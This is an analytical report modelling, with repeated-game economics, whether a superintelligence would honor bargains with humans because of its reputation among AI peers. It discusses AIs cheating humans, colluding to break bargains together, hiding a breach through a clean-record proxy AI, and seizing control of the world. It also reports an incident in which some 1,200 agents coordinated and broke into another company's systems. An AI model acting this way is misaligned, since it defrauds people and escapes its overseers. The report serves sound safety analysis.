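# How a Superintelligence's Reason to Keep Bargains with Humans Depends on Its Future Peers

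## Bargains that humans cannot enforce, and why other AIs might matter

A superintelligence is an AI so much more capable than humans at nearly everything that they can no longer overpower or punish it. None exists yet, but people who expect one have asked whether humans could strike a bargain with it in advance. Humans would do something for an AI now, and the AI would owe them something later, such as a lasting share of the world's resources. But when the time came for the AI to keep its side of the bargain, humans could not force it to. One proposed solution relies on other powerful AIs, which would see the AI cheat humans and treat it worse in their own dealings with it. How strongly this would deter cheating is partly a question for the theory of repeated games, which studies how the prospect of future dealings changes what an agent does today.

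### The enforcement problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out the basic case in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, a young AI that could become a superintelligence is indifferent to what humans want, but humans can still shut it down. They offer to let it grow if it promises to devote a significant fraction of the universe's resources to a future that humans would consider wonderful. The AI accepts and grows. When the time comes for it to keep its promise, the humans cannot enforce the bargain, because their side of it was to give up their only security, the ability to shut the AI down.

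Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break the bargain and keep the resources it promised. They think it is unlikely to value promise-keeping for its own sake. It also has no practical reason to honor the bargain, since the people it owes cannot punish it and the resources are useful for whatever else it wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans could not verify a superintelligence's commitment to a deal, even if both sides would gain from it and the AI were clever enough to bind itself. In their example, a reckless developer is two months from building a rival superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the first AI, so the first AI badly wants a deal. But humans could not tell a real commitment from a lie, or from an honest mistake about what the AI will want once it has matured. They would also have to trust any tool the AI offered for checking its mind.

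Yudkowsky and Soares compare a realistic AI to a used-car salesman. In their example, a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay only if more than four in five of the cars work, and a sharp salesman who spots such a buyer will bring out the broken ones. He may still be honest with a car mechanic. Yudkowsky and Soares think a realistic AI would likewise keep its deals with agents who can tell a dealkeeper from a dealbreaker, and cheat the rest.

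In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. MIRI researchers studied programs that play this game after reading each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and the researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate. Two superintelligences might manage something similar by inspecting each other's minds, but humans could not inspect a superintelligence's mind this way. Once released, it could reason that humans would have released any AI that made convincing promises, so it would gain nothing by keeping its own.

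Some recent proposals avoid the problem by having the AI fulfill its side of the deal first. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes deals in which an AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans pay it afterwards if it complied. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* limits such deals to early AIs that don't have a good chance of taking over. The main worry in these deals is whether the humans will pay. Even so, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* lists AIs' inability to credibly promise anything humans can't verify in the short term as an underrated problem. A superintelligence's promise to give humans a permanent share of resources is an extreme case of this problem, because the promise would have to be kept indefinitely.

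### What bystanders can do

People mostly keep promises without being taken to court, and the usual explanation is reputation, meaning what others expect an agent to do based on what it has done. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this explanation for humans. A reputation for keeping promises is useful among people one will deal with repeatedly.

A superintelligence has reason to protect its reputation among humans only as long as their cooperation is useful to it or their hostility could harm it. Neither is true if it can do everything humans do, better and faster. In game theory terms, it has reached the last round of a repeated game and knows it. Humans can no longer respond to what it does, so it has no future dealings with them to protect.

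That reasoning covers two parties, the AI and the humans it made a promise to. Adding a third changes it. Suppose a market trader sells a broken watch to a traveler who is leaving town that evening and will never return. If the two of them are alone, the trader keeps the money and faces no consequences. But if a dozen regular customers are watching, the trader may lose their business for years, even though the traveler did nothing to cause this and has no power over anyone in the market. The regulars need not like the traveler to stay away, because they don't want to buy a broken watch themselves.

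Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, mentions some more elaborate versions from modern commerce in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). A passenger whose airline never provided the flight can tell everyone online, and companies can check credit ratings for similar failures by customers. In each case, strangers penalize whoever broke the bargain, and they do so for their own reasons. This is attractive for humans facing a superintelligence because the penalty doesn't depend on their own ability to punish.

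### Peers, audiences and singletons

The regulars correspond to the superintelligence's peers, which are separate agents with their own goals and enough power that their cooperation or hostility matters to it. Humans will no longer be peers by the time the superintelligence has to keep its side of the bargain. Its own copies don't qualify either, because copies that serve one goal count as one agent, however many machines they run on. Yudkowsky and Soares draw nearly the same boundary in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of their supplement, where they count any amount of cognitive machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as a single AI.

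The audience is made up of the peers who may learn how a superintelligence treated humans and deal with it differently as a result. This audience can be small even when there are many peers, if most of them cannot find out how it treated humans or do not care.

A superintelligence can also have no peers at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) says such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine with no rival able to challenge it would be one example, and a democratic world republic another. Bostrom allows that a singleton might form because all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally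 the same values, and that it might contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own ends. The existence of many AIs therefore doesn't prove that a superintelligence has peers watching whether it keeps its bargains. However, a world government would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations lay within reach of Earth.

The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several comparably powerful agents coexist. The outcome is persistent if that coexistence lasts. Persistence matters because other agents can give a superintelligence a reason to honor a very long-running obligation to humans only while they are around to see whether it does.

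### Other reasons to keep a promise

A superintelligence might keep its side of a bargain for reasons other than its reputation. It might be honorable, or some legal authority might compel it. It might also care about humans, in which case it would probably leave them something even without a bargain. These motives are easy to confuse with concern for reputation because in ordinary life they all lead people to keep their promises.

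Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans evolved an instinctive distaste for cheating because the alternative, keeping promises only when their reputation was at stake, was harder to evolve. The benefits of a good reputation lie in the distant future, which made it difficult for natural selection to favor genes for such selective honesty, and the simpler instinct worked well enough. They doubt that AI training will happen to produce the same instinct. If they are right, a superintelligence would keep its word whenever, and only when, it calculated that the benefit to its reputation made doing so worthwhile. Reputation would then be nearly its only reason to keep a bargain.

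In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits. They do not expect courts to enforce a peace treaty between humans and AIs, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. They rely instead on small, ordinary trades, such as computing power for a cancer cure, which courts can enforce and which add up over time to more than either side could gain from war. This works only if AIs still have something to fear from humans or something to gain from trading with them. Salib told Filan that an AI can be too strong for their initial model if its chance of losing a conflict, or of losing too much in winning one, is low enough.

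In the same interview, Filan asked whether reputation could enforce bargains without any law. Salib answered that reputation matters a lot in the economy but depends on law. People who have managed with reputation alone, as in the cases Robert Ellickson collected in *Order Without Law*, have tended to belong to tight communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly and on a small scale. A handful of long-lived superintelligences could well form such a community, but humans would be outsiders to it, and a bargain over a share of the universe would be far larger than the dealings in Ellickson's cases.

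If no peer could ever find out, a superintelligence would still keep its bargain with humans out of honor or care, but not out of concern for its reputation or because of legal compulsion. In a world of superintelligences, legal compulsion may not be a separate reason, since any court able to compel one would need its peers' power to do so.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that powerful minds might spare weak ones out of concern for their dealings with each other goes back at least to the economist Robin Hanson. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered a world full of "uploads", human minds copied into computers, and asked why short people do not rise up tonight and kill all the tall ones. Part of the answer was that blond people might be next, and nobody could say where the killing would end.

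In 2009 Hanson applied this to AI in a blog post, "Prefer Law to Values". It argued that choosing what sort of robots to have in the far future is like choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they should care less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they respect property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, humans could live on their savings. Commenters asked why the robots would not just exterminate all humans. The next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson replied that people today could kill retirees but don't, because the first such act would make the next one easier to organize and give everyone more reason to fear being its target. Hanson added that this protection depends on robots being well integrated into society and gaining their power gradually and peacefully.

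Hanson returned to the idea several times. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, from April 2010, recommended that humans and robots live among each other and share institutions. *Chalmers Reply #2* later came closest to a bargain, proposing that older generations sign contracts that pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. Their descendants would hesitate to break these contracts for fear that the whole practice of contracting would collapse. Katja Grace, who had first found Hanson's claim unlikely, developed it in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, which treats law as a commitment by those with most of the power to side with the victims of any attack. When Hanson repeated the argument in the book *The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), judged it much weaker than it looks.

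The dispute revived in 2025 and 2026. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, argues that AIs with property of their own would leave human property alone for fear of the precedent that taking it would set. He credits Hanson's 2009 post as a forerunner. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, which requires AIs that want human labor, Assadi's is meant to hold even when humans do no useful work. Simon Lermen argued the opposite in *On owning galaxies* in January 2026. He described property rights as entries in government databases that always rest on somebody's power, and said it would be very strange if they outlived the arrival of something more powerful. Filan (2026) interviewed Assadi the next month in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, and doubted that a rule that exists to keep productive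 agents working would also protect humans who produce nothing.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Assadi concedes that if one AI quickly surpassed all of civilization, there would be no other agents to draw lessons from its actions, so it would have no instrumental reason not to steal everything. They disagree about the multipolar case.

Most of this literature is about property in general, and it conflates two mechanisms. A peer that sees an AI betray humans might conclude that this AI breaks its word, which is reputation in the strict sense. Or it might conclude that nobody's holdings are safe any more, a fear about the system that could arise even if the peer blamed no one. Either mechanism could support a bargain with humans.

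### What the answer depends on

Whether an audience gives a superintelligence enough reason to pay depends on five things, all of which are already present at the market stall.

- Number is how many separate regulars the trader has. For a superintelligence it is the count of peers, with copies and close allies taken out.
- Power is how much each regular's custom is worth, or how much harm each could do. Strong peers can also be dangerous to humans, because several AIs might break their bargains together and share the proceeds.
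- Duration is how long the regulars will keep coming. A trader who is closing for good on Saturday can cheat whomever he likes on Friday, and a multipolar world can close too, by conquest or by merger.
- Visibility is the chance that a peer learns of a breach. The trader may have sold the watch in a back room.
- Spillover is the share of its dealings that a peer withdraws once it has learned. Regulars who believe that the trader cheats only travelers may go on shopping there.

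Strength in one of these conditions cannot make up for the complete absence of another. A hundred powerful and permanent witnesses would not help humans if none of them objected to how humans were treated. The two camps disagree most about whether other AIs would object. Assadi expects AIs to see the treatment of humans as a warning about their own future. Yudkowsky and Soares think one AI would no more consider another a thief for robbing humans than a person would consider a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen.

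## When a reputation is worth more than a broken promise

A market trader who could sell a traveler a broken watch must weigh what the traveler will pay against the business he would lose from his regulars. A superintelligence considering whether to break its bargain with humans faces the same trade-off, with more to gain and lose. The model below is a simplification made for this report, though both of its results closely resemble results in the economics of reputation.

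Each year the superintelligence gains an amount S, the peer surplus, from cooperating with its peers. The gain might come from trade, or just from not having to guard against attack. If the AI breaks its bargain with humans, each peer has a chance v (the visibility) of learning about it. Starting the next year, a peer that learns of the breach permanently withdraws a share q (the spillover) of its dealings. The AI doesn't care about humans, so only its peers' reaction can deter it from breaking the bargain.

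After a breach, the AI expects to lose vqS a year. Suppose its surplus S is 10 units a year, each peer has an even chance of finding out (v = 0.5), and those that do cut their dealings by 40 percent (q = 0.4). The AI then expects to lose a fifth of its surplus, or 2 units a year. These numbers are illustrative, because there is no data on superintelligences.

The last parameter is the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight the AI puts on a payoff one year later. At δ = 0.99, a unit next year is worth 0.99 units now, and a unit in a hundred years is worth about 0.37.

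### A single temptation

Suppose first that a breach brings a one-time gain G. For example, the AI might seize a stock of fuel it had promised to leave to humans and burn it within the year.

The AI collects G now and starts losing vqS next year. In today's terms its losses are δvqS next year, δ²vqS the year after, and so on forever. Call the total L. Everything after the first of these losses is the same endless series pushed back by a year, so L = δvqS + δL, which gives L = δvqS/(1−δ). The AI refuses the temptation if

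G ≤ δvqS/(1−δ).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.99 × 2 / 0.01 = 198. The AI would turn down any one-time gain of up to 198 units, which is nearly twenty years of what it gets from its peers.

The formula follows the standard condition for cooperation in a repeated game, given in *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022): the most a player can gain by cheating once must be no more than δ/(1−δ) times what it loses in each later period. In the usual version, all cooperation ends after someone cheats. Here only part of it ends, so the loss per period is vqS instead of S. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) also describes partial withdrawal, in which the prospect of losing some fraction of its customers after a bad product can keep a seller honest.

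### A share that humans receive every year

Most of what humans would want from a superintelligence is a lasting share of resources, which costs the AI something every year. Call this cost c. If the AI breaks the bargain, it saves c this year, c next year and so on, which is worth c/(1−δ) in today's terms. Its loss of business with peers is the same as before, so it keeps the bargain if

c/(1−δ) ≤ δvqS/(1−δ).

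The factor 1/(1−δ) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

c ≤ δvqS.

In the example, this limit is 1.98 units a year. The AI therefore keeps a bargain in which it gives up 1 unit a year, because ending the bargain would save it the equivalent of 100 units today but lose it 198.

Cabral derives a special case of the yearly limit, with a surplus of 1, perfect visibility and complete withdrawal. A seller can spend e to make a product that works, or skip the effort and sell a dud. Buyers pay 1 either way, but those who get a dud never come back. Honesty is worth (1−e)/(1−δ) to the seller and cheating is worth 1, so the seller stays honest if e is no greater than δ.

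If the AI had no peers, S and both limits would be zero. It would take even the smallest gain and give humans nothing, no matter how patient it was.

Even with peers, the yearly limit can be lower than humans might hope. Suppose the AI's own resources yield 100 units a year on top of the 10 it gains from its peers. Keeping a promise to give humans a tenth of those resources would mean giving up 10 units a year. The AI would break that promise even if every peer were certain to find out and cut off all dealings, because the limit would then be 9.9 units. At the visibility and spillover assumed above, it would give up just under 2 percent of its own resources.

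Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds a similar limit in a model of bargaining between humans and AI. An AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them will accept a deal that leaves them better off than they were before AI only if the share of resources the deal gives them is smaller than the fraction of its output the AI would lose in a breakdown. In the model, humans have to inflict that loss themselves, and a loss of a given size becomes a smaller fraction of the AI's output as the AI grows. Peers that grew along with the AI might keep the loss large.

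### What patience changes

Very patient AIs would guard their reputations carefully against one-time temptations, since they have so much future to lose. But their patience makes almost no difference when a permanent share is at stake. The table varies only δ and keeps the other numbers in the example fixed.

| Discount factor δ | Largest one-time gain the AI refuses | Largest yearly cost it will bear |
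|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 1.98 |
| 0.999 | 1,998 | 1.998 |

Going from 0.9 to 0.999 multiplies the one-time limit by 111 but raises the yearly limit by only 11 percent. The yearly limit cannot exceed vqS, which is 2 here.

A more patient AI cares more about its future dealings with peers, but it also cares more, by the same factor, about everything it could do in future with the humans' share. The δ that remains in the yearly limit reflects only the year's delay before peers react, and it would disappear if they reacted at once. So an argument that superintelligences will keep their bargains because they think in millions of years works for a stock of fuel but fails for a galaxy, which keeps benefiting whoever holds it.

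Patience does help a permanent bargain in another way. Suppose the AI is already paying humans 1 unit a year when an unusual opportunity arises that requires breaking the bargain. Breaking it would bring the one-time gain plus the 100 units saved by ending the payments, so the AI resists one-time gains up to 98 instead of 198. At δ = 0.9 it would resist gains only up to 8, and at δ = 0.999 up to 998. If it were already paying the full 1.98 a year, any one-time gain would be enough to end the bargain. Humans dealing with a patient AI should therefore ask for clearly less than the most it would pay, because the gap protects them when breaking the bargain becomes unusually tempting.

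Cabral makes a related point about loans. A borrower whose returns fluctuate is harder to trust than one with steady returns and the same average, because repaying has to be worthwhile for the borrower even in the worst year.

### Why peers would withdraw

So far the 40 percent withdrawal is an assumption. Peers also gain from dealing with the AI, so they lose something by withdrawing, and no authority can force them to do it. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, calls an arrangement self-enforcing when the parties' coordinated actions are consistent with their individual incentives, and remarks that at some level all enforcement is of this kind. The peers' withdrawal, like the AI's promise, therefore has to be self-enforcing.

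Economists use the word "reputation" for two theories of how it could be worth more than a broken promise. Cabral distinguishes them by whether agents expect someone to do something or believe someone to be something.

#### Withdrawal as punishment

In the punishment theory, the peers all understand that anyone who betrays humans loses some of their cooperation. They don't need to learn anything about the AI's character for this to work. After a breach, each peer expects the AI to stop cooperating on part of their business, so the peer stops too. The AI expects this, so it has no reason to continue either. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, describe the familiar prisoner's dilemma version, in which two patient players cooperate every time because the first betrayal would set off mutual betrayal forever.

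This shows that such a punishment is possible, but not that it is likely. Roughly, by the folk theorem, the best-known result about repeated games, players who are patient enough and see everything can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could limit it to. Some of these outcomes include a boycott on behalf of humans, but in others the AIs punish only betrayals of each other. The AIs might well prefer the second kind, since the one that owes humans saves its payments and the rest lose nothing.

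The peers would have to settle on the outcome that protects humans. Wolitzky notes that the standard results assume players coordinate on the desired equilibrium, a gap that Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis call the problem of the "missing choreographer". Humans might try to fill this role while they still have influence, for instance by getting early AIs to agree publicly on a rule. But the rule would have to survive after humans could no longer insist on it.

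The boycott would also have to survive renegotiation. After a breach, it hurts both the AI and its peers, so they could do better by agreeing to ignore the breach. Watson makes this point about contracts that require the parties to throw money away, or give it to an outsider, after a bad outcome. Once that outcome occurs, the parties have a joint incentive to release themselves from the requirement.

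In a lending model that Wolitzky discusses, Dean Karlan and colleagues treat friendships as collateral. A borrower can make a credible promise to a stranger if a chain of mutual friends vouches for it, because a default destroys the relationships along the chain. The model predicts that the loan can be no larger than the value of the weakest relationship in the chain, and survey data from two shantytowns in Lima fitted this prediction. If a superintelligence is the borrower and humans are the lender, a peer in the middle would need to value its relationship with humans as well as its relationship with the AI. If humans have nothing left to offer the peer, the chain would not make the AI's promise credible.

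The Maghribi traders of the eleventh century are a contested example of collective punishment. Avner Greif argued that they kept their agents honest through a coalition that enforced contracts by reputation. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) reply in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* that the traders used formal legal mechanisms and that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition existed. Greif (2008) defends his account with quantitative and documentary evidence in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. Even if Greif is right, a closed coalition is weak evidence that peers would punish on behalf of outsiders.

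#### Withdrawal as learning

In the learning theory, peers are unsure what type of agent they are dealing with, and a breach is a clue. They withdraw out of ordinary caution, like the trader's regulars, and don't need to coordinate.

Suppose an AI's peers think there is a 50 percent chance that it keeps all its promises, a 40 percent chance that it keeps only those made to agents who can retaliate, and a 10 percent chance that it will cheat anyone. If it then betrays humans, its peers can rule out the first possibility, and the other two rise to 80 and 20 percent. The risk that it will cheat them has doubled, but it is still probably safe to deal with, so they might make somewhat fewer deals with it rather than stop altogether.

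If the AI's peers had been certain from the start that it kept promises only to agents who could retaliate, the breach would have taught them nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares expect roughly this behavior from AIs in general. The learning theory therefore needs some real doubt about whether all AIs are like that, and a connection between how an AI treats humans and how it treats its peers. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that for states this connection is often weak. When a state breaks a treaty, others should lower their trust only in agreements that are exposed to similar changes in cost and that the state values the same or less. A bargain with powerless humans could be the agreement a superintelligence values least, in which case breaking it would reveal little about the ones it needs.

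Where learning does work, it can be powerful. Mailath and Samuelson describe a firm that meets a new customer each period and chooses high or low effort. It earns 2 per period if it works hard and customers trust it, and 1 if it slacks and they don't. If customers know that the firm is purely calculating, a patient firm could end up with anything from 1 to 2. But if there is even a tiny chance that the firm is a type that always works hard, a patient, calculating firm can secure close to 2 by imitating that type. Each customer who expected low effort is surprised, and the surprises raise the estimated chance that the firm is the hardworking type until customers trust it. The learning theory can therefore predict that the good outcome will happen, which the punishment theory can't.

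The result is strongest when a long-lived player faces a stream of short-lived ones. Mailath and Samuelson report that it weakens when both sides are long-lived, and weakens further when they are also equally patient, as superintelligences might be. A long-lived partner may hold back even from an agent it expects to behave well, because it fears how that agent will react later. Reputations of this kind can also wear out. If others see a player's conduct only imperfectly, a calculating player will be tempted to cheat now and then, and under fairly general conditions the others eventually become almost sure that it is calculating. By then the player may already have received most of what it values from the reputation, but a promise to humans is supposed to hold in the distant future too.

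Both theories require that players can see enough of each other's past conduct and are likely to play again with someone. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among AI agents, gives these as two conditions under which reputation can support cooperation between players who may never meet again. Punishment also requires agreement among the peers, while learning requires doubt about the AI. Assadi relies on the fear of setting a precedent, which seems closer to punishment because it concerns what agents expect from each other more than what they have discovered about one of them.

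### What the model leaves out

The two limiting cases isolate the effect of an audience, so they omit several other factors that could make a superintelligence more or less likely to keep a bargain.

- Humans might still produce something the AI wants. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that holds back from taking everything because humans could flee to a rival AI, or because robbing them today would leave less to take tomorrow. Rivals matter in Thompson's model as competitors for human output, and they need no opinion about broken promises.
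- The AI might care about humans, which Mohseni represents as a weight on human welfare in the AI's own payoff.
- Peers might forgive. If they returned after ten years although the AI was still not paying, the one-time limit in the example would fall from 198 to about 19, and the yearly limit from 1.98 to about 0.19.
- Costs and benefits might change. A share of everything the AI owns becomes more expensive as it expands. If the yearly cost began at 1 and grew by 1 percent a year while the peer surplus stayed at 10, it would pass the limit after 69 years, and the AI would stop paying.
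- Peers might disappear, join in the breach, or be easy to deceive. The model treats them as permanent and uninvolved, with a fixed chance of finding out.

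## How many peers there will be, and what their number changes

A superintelligence's peers are hard to count because one AI can run on many machines at once. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the machinery seriously competes with itself, and by that test a million copies that pursue the same goal are still one agent. None of the copies would shun the others for cheating humans, since the gains serve the goal they all share.

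There will be many copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top AI researchers, once models reach that level. The paper also describes a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had assigned to separate cybersecurity tests coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Although the agents had separate assignments, they arguably counted as one agent because they weren't competing with each other.

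The number of companies is no better a guide to the number of peers. Two systems from the same laboratory are separate agents if training leaves them with different goals, while systems from rival laboratories could be one agent if their goals coincide. Thousands of owners could also run the same open-weight model, which anyone can download, for opposed purposes, and copies that really pursued their owners' purposes would count separately. Where one AI ends and another begins matters a good deal when counting the peers who might punish a betrayal, because a copy that shares the betrayer's goal has no reason to do so, although Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the question is more semantic than substantive.

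### What each extra peer adds

More peers make a reputation worth more if each one brings the AI something the others can't, such as its own technology. In the earlier example, the peer surplus S was 10 units a year. If that came from five peers worth 2 units each, fifty such peers would bring 100 units a year, and the AI would give humans ten times as much to keep the peers' goodwill.

But the AI may need only a limited amount from outside. If it splits the same purchases among fifty peers instead of five, S stays at 10 and each peer matters less.

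The AI may also be able to replace the peers it loses. In the model, withdrawn dealings were gone for good, but an AI with many peers could deal instead with those who haven't heard about the breach or don't mind it. If it recovers a fraction f of what it loses, the most it will pay humans each year falls from δvqS to δ(1−f)vqS. The table shows this limit for the earlier values of δ = 0.99, v = 0.5 and q = 0.4. The last column assumes that the AI recovers nothing when it has one peer, half of its losses when it has five, and nine-tenths when it has fifty.

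| Number of peers | Each peer adds 2 units | Total stays at 10 units | Total stays at 10, and the AI finds replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.396 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 19.8 | 1.98 | 0.198 |

So the same increase in numbers can raise the limit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The last column seems the most realistic for ordinary trade, because superintelligences that can each do nearly everything would be close substitutes for one another. Peace is different because an AI that loses one supplier can find another, but peace with its other peers doesn't make up for an attack by one of them. To the extent that S consists of not having to fight, each new peer with the power to attack adds to it.

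A cheat can also find new partners by changing its name. Wolitzky notes that people who get bad ratings in an online marketplace can usually quit and rejoin under another name, so they never do worse than a newcomer. One remedy is for established members to give newcomers poor terms at first. A superintelligence might similarly build an AI with a clean record and trade through it. If there were only five peers, they would surely wonder where the new AI had come from, but among thousands it might pass unnoticed.

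### Competition and the price of a good name

Economists have studied a closely related question, whether competition makes sellers more honest. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models sellers whose only reason to keep a promise is repeat business. Even though every customer learns of any cheating by the next period and nobody forgets it, a seller in a perfectly competitive market always cheats. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a good product, so the seller makes no profit on honest sales and loses nothing when customers leave.

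Sellers stay honest only if the price includes a premium that, over all their future sales, is worth more than cheating once. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

Suppose a good watch costs the trader $60, a dud costs him $40, and his discount factor δ is 0.9. *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (Kranton, 2003) gives a formula for the lowest price that keeps him honest. If his market share is steady, the price must exceed the cost of a good watch by (1−δ)/δ times the difference in cost, which is $2.22 here. At $62.22, selling a dud earns him $22.22 once, while staying honest earns him $2.22 a year, which is also worth $22.22 today. At $60, he would still earn $20 from a dud but nothing from staying honest.

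Kranton then asks whether this premium would survive competition for customers. A seller's incentive to be honest today depends on the prices it expects to charge later, so a rival could charge $61 this year and still credibly promise good watches. If price cuts win customers who stay, sellers will keep undercutting each other, and there may be no equilibrium in which they sell good watches. Kranton suggests that professional associations can solve this problem by restraining competition. AIs might form similar associations, but an association that could stop its members from undercutting each other could presumably also organize them to break their bargains with humans together.

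Competition need not entirely remove the incentive to keep bargains. In Klein and Leffler's account, sellers may spend their premium on things they cannot resell, such as advertising for a brand name. Their profits then look ordinary, but a seller who cheats still loses the investment. Similarly, a superintelligence that had built expensive equipment useful only in joint projects with its peers would lose that investment if it cheated and they stopped working with it.

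Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, argues that competition can make sellers work harder. A monopolist that always did its best would eventually convince customers that it was a good firm. They would then blame any failure on bad luck, so it could slack off safely. Customers with a choice of firms can leave as soon as a rival looks slightly better. In the equilibrium Hörner studies, they leave after a single bad experience. This keeps good firms working hard, but it also drives unlucky ones out of business.

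The more peers there are, the less each one loses by refusing to deal with an AI that has betrayed humans, because it has other partners. The AI also loses less when a peer withdraws, because it can find a replacement.

Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, shows that having more rivals can either strengthen or weaken a firm's reason to stay honest. In the model, one firm that might cheat competes with rivals that never do. More rivals reduce what the firm can earn with a good reputation, but they also reduce what it can earn without one, because its customers can go elsewhere. In one numerical example, the firm stays honest if it has between 3 and 23 rivals and cheats if it has fewer or more.

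Those particular numbers deserve little weight. With ten rivals, the firm's advantage from honesty is less than 1 percent of one period's profit. The example also assumes a very impatient firm, with a discount factor of 0.51. At 0.99, the same condition holds for up to about 1,760 rivals. In this model, however, honesty always loses its advantage once there are enough rivals. Meccheri and Fanti similarly find that employers' promises of discretionary bonuses become unsustainable once too many firms compete.

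In all these models, only a cheat's own customers or workers might stop dealing with it. A superintelligence's peers would be reacting to someone else's loss, so they might care much less.

### Who does the punishing

An extra peer might also make the others less willing to shun a promise-breaker. A peer that shuns one gives up some good deals, while every peer benefits if the shunning deters future betrayals. Suppose that one peer loses 1 unit by shunning and that the resulting deterrence is worth 6 units, spread evenly over all the peers. If there are five of them, the peer gets back 1.2 units, so it will shun out of self-interest. If there are fifty, it gets back only 0.12 units and will leave the shunning to others.

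*Reputation Failure* (Arbel, 2019) describes this problem in consumer reviews. Information about sellers is a public good, so a consumer who produces it gets only part of the benefit, and consumers produce too little. Wolitzky similarly asks why a buyer who will never meet the seller again would leave a rating.

This is a bigger problem for the punishment theory than for the learning theory, because a peer that distrusts an AI will withdraw to protect itself, whatever the others do. But someone still has to make the effort to find out how the AI treated humans, and keeping track of everyone's conduct gets harder as the group grows.

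With only one peer, the AI cannot replace the partner it would lose by breaking a bargain, and the peer cannot leave the punishing to others. But the peer can't replace the AI either, so it may forgive a great deal. The two could also settle everything, including what happens to the humans, in a single conversation. A few peers would probably deter a breach better, because losing any one of them would still hurt the AI, and each would have other partners to turn to. With many peers, the threat of losing trade would deter a breach less and less, and only the fear of attack would clearly keep growing. It is very unclear how many peers count as "a few", because Bar-Isaac's ceiling moves a long way when one parameter changes.

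### Could one AI leave the others behind?

The number of peers also depends on whether one AI outgrows the rest before they become superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a hard question. They find it plausible that some breakthrough would give one AI a first-mover advantage large enough for it to control the world. They add that several AIs might merge or build a joint successor, which would later reduce the number of peers.

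The best-studied kind of breakthrough is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs take over AI research and build better AIs that do it even faster, using roughly the same stock of chips. Software matters most here because developers can deploy an improved model almost at once, whereas chip factories take years to build.

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth analyzed this process with a model economists use for innovation. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Once AIs do all the research, doubling their efficiency also doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Each doubling then comes faster than the one before if r is above 1, but takes longer if r is below 1, so that progress fades. A follow-up, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence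 explosion be?*, adds other factors, including how far software is from its ultimate limits and how much is lost when more researchers work in parallel.

Chan and colleagues work through an example based on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, these imply that each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, and a year's worth of today's progress then takes about five weeks. But the estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90 percent credible interval includes values below 1, which would mean no explosion.

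Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 5 to 10 percent. He thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that r for AI has recently been above 1. The estimate of r he considers most reliable, based on the chess program Stockfish, is the lowest. Outside AI, r is typically below 1 where the measurements are good, as with soybean yields, although estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5.

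He lowers his estimate further because past progress relied on growing supplies of chips and data. An explosion would happen too quickly for anyone to build many more chips, and AIs would have to generate all their own data. He points out that you can discover new facts about chess while sitting in a room, but not about geography.

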